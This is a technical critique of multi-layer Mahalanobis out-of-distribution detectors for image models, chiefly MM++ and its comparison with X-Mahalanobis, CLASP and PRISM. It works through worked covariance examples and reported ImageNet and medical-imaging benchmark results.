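$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1+1+2\cdot0.9}{1-0.9^2}=\frac{3.8}{0.19}=20 .$$

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. When the first feature is 1, the second should be near 0.9, with a variance of 0.19. If the second is actually $-1$, it misses by 1.9, which adds $1.9^2/0.19=19$ to the first feature's score of 1, for a total of 20. Only about 5 in 100,000 familiar inputs would score higher if the features were Gaussian. The example in MathWorks' documentation for *mahal* estimates the covariance from 1,000 simulated points with the same correlation and gets 20.4.

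The joint score isn't always the more sensitive of the two, as a few other points show.

| Input | Sum of layer scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 20 |
| (3, 3) | 18 | 9.5 |

At $(3,3)$ both layers deviate in the way that familiar inputs vary together, so the second deviation adds little to the joint score. About 0.9% of familiar inputs exceed this point's joint score of 9.5, while only 0.2% exceed its sum of 18. A joint model is therefore better for inputs whose layers disagree, but a sum can be better for inputs that deviate in the same familiar direction at every depth.

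If features from different layers are uncorrelated, their joint covariance is block-diagonal, with one block per layer, and the joint distance is the unweighted sum of the per-layer distances. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) explicitly makes this assumption to split a text network's feature space into layers.

Hossain and colleagues write that the diagonal blocks of the joint inverse reproduce the single-layer detectors, but this is true only if the layers are uncorrelated. In the example, the diagonal entries of the inverse are $1/0.19\approx5.3$, whereas each single-layer detector uses a weight of 1.

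### The cost of joining layers

A ViT-B/16 has 768 features per layer, so joining two layers gives 1,536. The number of free entries in the covariance rises fourfold, from about 295,000 to 1.18 million. Joining all twelve layers would take it to 42 million.

Hossain and colleagues say shrinkage is necessary because the joined vectors have far more features than each class has images. That would matter if each class had its own covariance, but the tied covariance is estimated from all classes together, and even the smaller of their two training sets has about 116,000 images. If the features were Gaussian, errors in a covariance estimated from that many images would raise the average score of new familiar inputs by less than 2%.

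Near-duplicate features are a more likely cause of trouble. Residual connections can make features in different transformer layers very similar, so some combinations of them hardly vary. If the correlation in the example were 0.999 instead of 0.9, a mismatch of $(0.1,-0.1)$ would score 20. Small departures from the fitted Gaussian could therefore dominate the score.

Shrinkage limits this, but it also weakens the signal the joint model is meant to detect. With a correlation of 0.9 and a shrinkage weight of 0.1, the correlation becomes 0.81 and the score of $(1,-1)$ falls from 20 to about 10.5. As the weight approaches 1, the score approaches the sum of 2.

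Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of MM++'s parts using a ViT-B/16. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer, original lengths | 70.94% | 85.00% |
| Penultimate layer, length one (Mahalanobis++) | 74.86% | 73.05% |
| Layers chosen by entropy alone, pseudo-inverse | 73.47% | 83.53% |
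| Penultimate and chosen layer, pseudo-inverse | 76.09% | 71.30% |
| Penultimate and chosen layer, shrinkage | 84.35% | 53.80% |

Joining a second layer without shrinkage raised AUROC by only about one point over Mahalanobis++, and shrinkage added another eight. On the penultimate layer alone, shrinkage changed AUROC by at most 0.03 points, though that test used five other unfamiliar datasets.

The comparison lacks a row for the sum of the two layers' separate Mahalanobis++ scores. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the correlations between layers and how much from having a second layer.

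On the ViT-B/16, AUROC rises sharply from one layer to two, falls at three and then rises again. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the next layers in the ranking mostly repeat information while making the covariance noisier. They use two layers for every network, but the plots behind this choice show results on the OOD test sets, so the choice isn't entirely independent of OOD data.

The extra computation is small. Fitting took about 55 seconds, compared with 16 for Mahalanobis++, and scoring took 0.002 milliseconds per image.

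### Results on ImageNet-1K

The main competing method is X-Mahalanobis, which Tong Wei and colleagues presented in 2025. According to Hossain and colleagues, it sums the Mahalanobis distances from all layers of a transformer, with weights based on each layer's variance. It also fine-tunes a classifier on the familiar data, which took about 29 hours.

Hossain and colleagues report ImageNet-1K results only for a ViT-B/16. The table gives FPR95. The X-Mahalanobis figures come from the original X-Mahalanobis paper.

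| Unfamiliar set | Mahalanobis++ | MM++ | X-Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 63.70% | 54.45% | 29.80% |
| Textures | 48.26% | 14.52% | 11.70% |
| Places | 64.11% | 55.58% | 37.78% |
| iNaturalist | 5.15% | 5.71% | 2.26% |
| SUN (scenes) | 53.47% | 49.66% | 46.00% |
| Average | 46.94% | 35.98% | 25.51% |

MM++ lowers the average by 11 points compared with Mahalanobis++, but more than half of that comes from Textures. Without that set, the gain is about five points. On iNaturalist, the single layer does slightly better. A large gain on textures is to be expected, because intermediate layers still represent fine surface detail.

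X-Mahalanobis has the lowest FPR95 on every set. This doesn't show that summing is better than joining, because X-Mahalanobis also uses a fine-tuned network and twelve layers instead of two. Hossain and colleagues describe the method inconsistently. Their formula gives each layer its own covariance, which would work with layers of any width, yet they leave the method out of their tests on Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, saying it requires layers of equal width.

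### Long-tailed ImageNet

ImageNet-LT is a subset of ImageNet in which the largest class has 1,280 images and the smallest has five. Hossain and colleagues use it to fit the means and covariance, but they use public networks trained on the full ImageNet. The experiment therefore tests whether the detector works with unbalanced reference data, but not whether it works with networks trained on such data.

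Hossain and colleagues call four of the six unfamiliar sets near-OOD: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-ES, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. All four contain known classes under changed conditions, and the paper describes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES as covariate shifts. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. The other two, NINCO and OpenImages-O, contain new classes. The paper counts both as far-OOD, although other studies treat NINCO as near-OOD.

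Separating the two kinds of set changes the picture. The table gives average AUROC.

| Network | Changed conditions, Mahalanobis++ | Changed conditions, MM++ | New classes, Mahalanobis++ | New classes, MM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.8% | 78.9% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Swin-T | 75.9% | 80.6% | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 75.1% | 77.1% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| EVA02-S | 72.6% | 83.4% | 92.3% | 84.8% |

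MM++ detects changed conditions better on all four networks. It hardly improves the detection of new classes on the first three and makes it much worse on EVA02-S, where FPR95 on OpenImages-O rose from 20.35% to 66.96%. The second layer seems to make the detector more sensitive to appearance in general, at least on these networks.

On the ViT-B/16, X-Mahalanobis does worse than MM++ on changed conditions (76.9% AUROC) and better on new classes (96.6%). Averaged over all six sets, MM++ has a slightly higher AUROC (83.91% against 83.46%), but X-Mahalanobis has a lower FPR95 (47.95% against 50.20%).

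Hossain and colleagues tested 33 networks on the four sets with changed conditions. MM++ had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis++ for 22 of the networks.

| Family (number of networks) | AUROC, Mahalanobis++ | AUROC, MM++ | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ | FPR95, MM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02 (4) | 71.6% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 59.1% |
| Vision transformers, augreg recipes (7) | 74.8% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 57.3% |
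| Swin and SwinV2 (5) | 74.4% | 77.0% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| ConvNeXt (5) | 73.8% | 75.3% | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| DeiT3 (8) | 72.5% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Other vision transformers (4) | 73.6% | 71.1% | 69.2% | 76.5% |

On DeiT3, a single layer matches MM++ on AUROC and beats it on FPR95, which was higher with MM++ on all eight networks. Hossain and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that DeiT3's heavy image augmentation makes its intermediate layers resemble the last one, so a second layer adds little. The paper doesn't discuss the largest failure, which was on SigLIP, a transformer pretrained on image-text pairs. There, FPR95 rose from 69.5% to 89.9% with MM++.

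Joining layers may also inflate the scores of rare classes, because shrinking the covariance doesn't correct errors in the estimated class means. If the features are Gaussian and the covariance is known, a new member of a class with $n$ training images has an average squared distance of $d(1+1/n)$ from the estimated mean. With five images, the excess over $d$ is about 154 for 768 features and 307 for 1,536. These are 3.9 and 5.5 times the standard deviation of the scores with a known mean, so a threshold shared by all classes would flag images from rare classes more often after joining.

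In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) trained an ordinary classifier on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, correcting only for class frequency. The Mahalanobis score from one layer had an AUROC of 46.5% with separate class covariances and unnormalized features. Scaling the feature vectors to length one raised it to 77.7%, and also pooling the covariance across classes raised it to 85.7%. Pooling without normalization gave 45.4%.

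Peng and colleagues found that rare classes had longer feature vectors in the networks they plotted, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.49, which helps explain why normalization mattered so much. They didn't try joining several layers.

### CLASP: selecting layers with text prompts

*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) also fits one Gaussian to features from several layers, but for medical vision–language models, which match images with text. For every layer, it computes the image's similarity to each of several text prompts that describe the familiar data, and uses these similarities as features alongside the image features.

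CLASP ranks layers by conditional mutual information. It starts with the last layer and repeatedly adds the layer whose prompt similarities reveal most about the last layer's image features, beyond what the layers already ranked reveal. For one prompt and Gaussian features, the measure is

$$\frac12\ln\frac{v_{\text{before}}}{v_{\text{after}}},$$

where $v_{\text{before}}$ is the variance of the new similarity given the layers already ranked, and $v_{\text{after}}$ is what remains once the image features are known too. If knowing them halves the variance, the layer gets $\frac12\ln2\approx0.35$.

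A second step determines how many layers to keep by testing whether a layer adds directions whose variance exceeds the change in the covariance caused by leaving out a group of the reference images. Neither step uses OOD data.

CLASP's joined vector is much smaller than the one in MM++. On microscope images of tumours, CLASP keeps three layers with ten prompts each and uses PCA to reduce the image features to 32. The Gaussian therefore covers 62 features and is estimated from 1,815 images.

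CLASP also standardizes every feature before shrinkage, while MM++ only scales each layer's vector to length one. Without standardizing, shrinkage can affect the joined layers very unequally. If two layers of equal width have average feature variances of 10 and 1, a shrinkage weight of 0.1 adds an amount equal to 5.5% of the first layer's average variance but 55% of the second's.

The results depend on the model. On tumour images from other sources, CLASP reached an AUROC of 87.5% with UniMedCLIP, compared with 80.5% for a Mahalanobis score on image features alone. With BioMedCLIP, CLASP did worse than the Mahalanobis score, at 70.6% compared with 73.0%. On chest X-rays with findings absent from the familiar data, CLASP's AUROC was between 57% and 66%.

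Islam and colleagues also compared ranking rules. On the tumour images, ordering layers by entropy gave an AUROC of 80.3% instead of 87.5%. This does not test the rule in MM++, because the entropy-based methods they criticise use the entropy of confidence scores on familiar images, not of a covariance spectrum. Ignoring all correlations, both within and between layers, lowered AUROC from 87.5% to 80.2%. That supports modelling correlations, but does not isolate the effect of those between layers.

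The exact layers may matter less than the selection rules suggest. When Islam and colleagues repeated the selection on about 80% of the familiar images, CLASP chose the same layers in only five of ten runs on the tumour images and three of ten on the X-rays, but the average AUROC stayed within one point of the original.

### Independent evidence for MM++

The results for MM++ come from a single June 2026 preprint by Hossain and colleagues, who plan to publish their code once the paper is accepted. No independent group appears to have replicated the entropy rule, the gains under changed conditions or the advantage of joint scores over sums of the same layers' scores.

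The closest independent support for MM++ is for the general approach of joining normalized layers. PRISM, from Krumpl and colleagues, also does this and made large gains on medical images. They define OOD inputs as members of new classes, so their results cover the kind of input on which MM++ gained least.

PRISM also treats disagreement between layers differently, because it doesn't divide by variance outside its 512 main directions. In the two-feature example, the direction $(1,-1)$ holds only 5% of the variance. If disagreements between real layers also lie mostly in such directions, PRISM gives them far less weight than MM++, and its success would provide little evidence about the effect that MM++ relies on.
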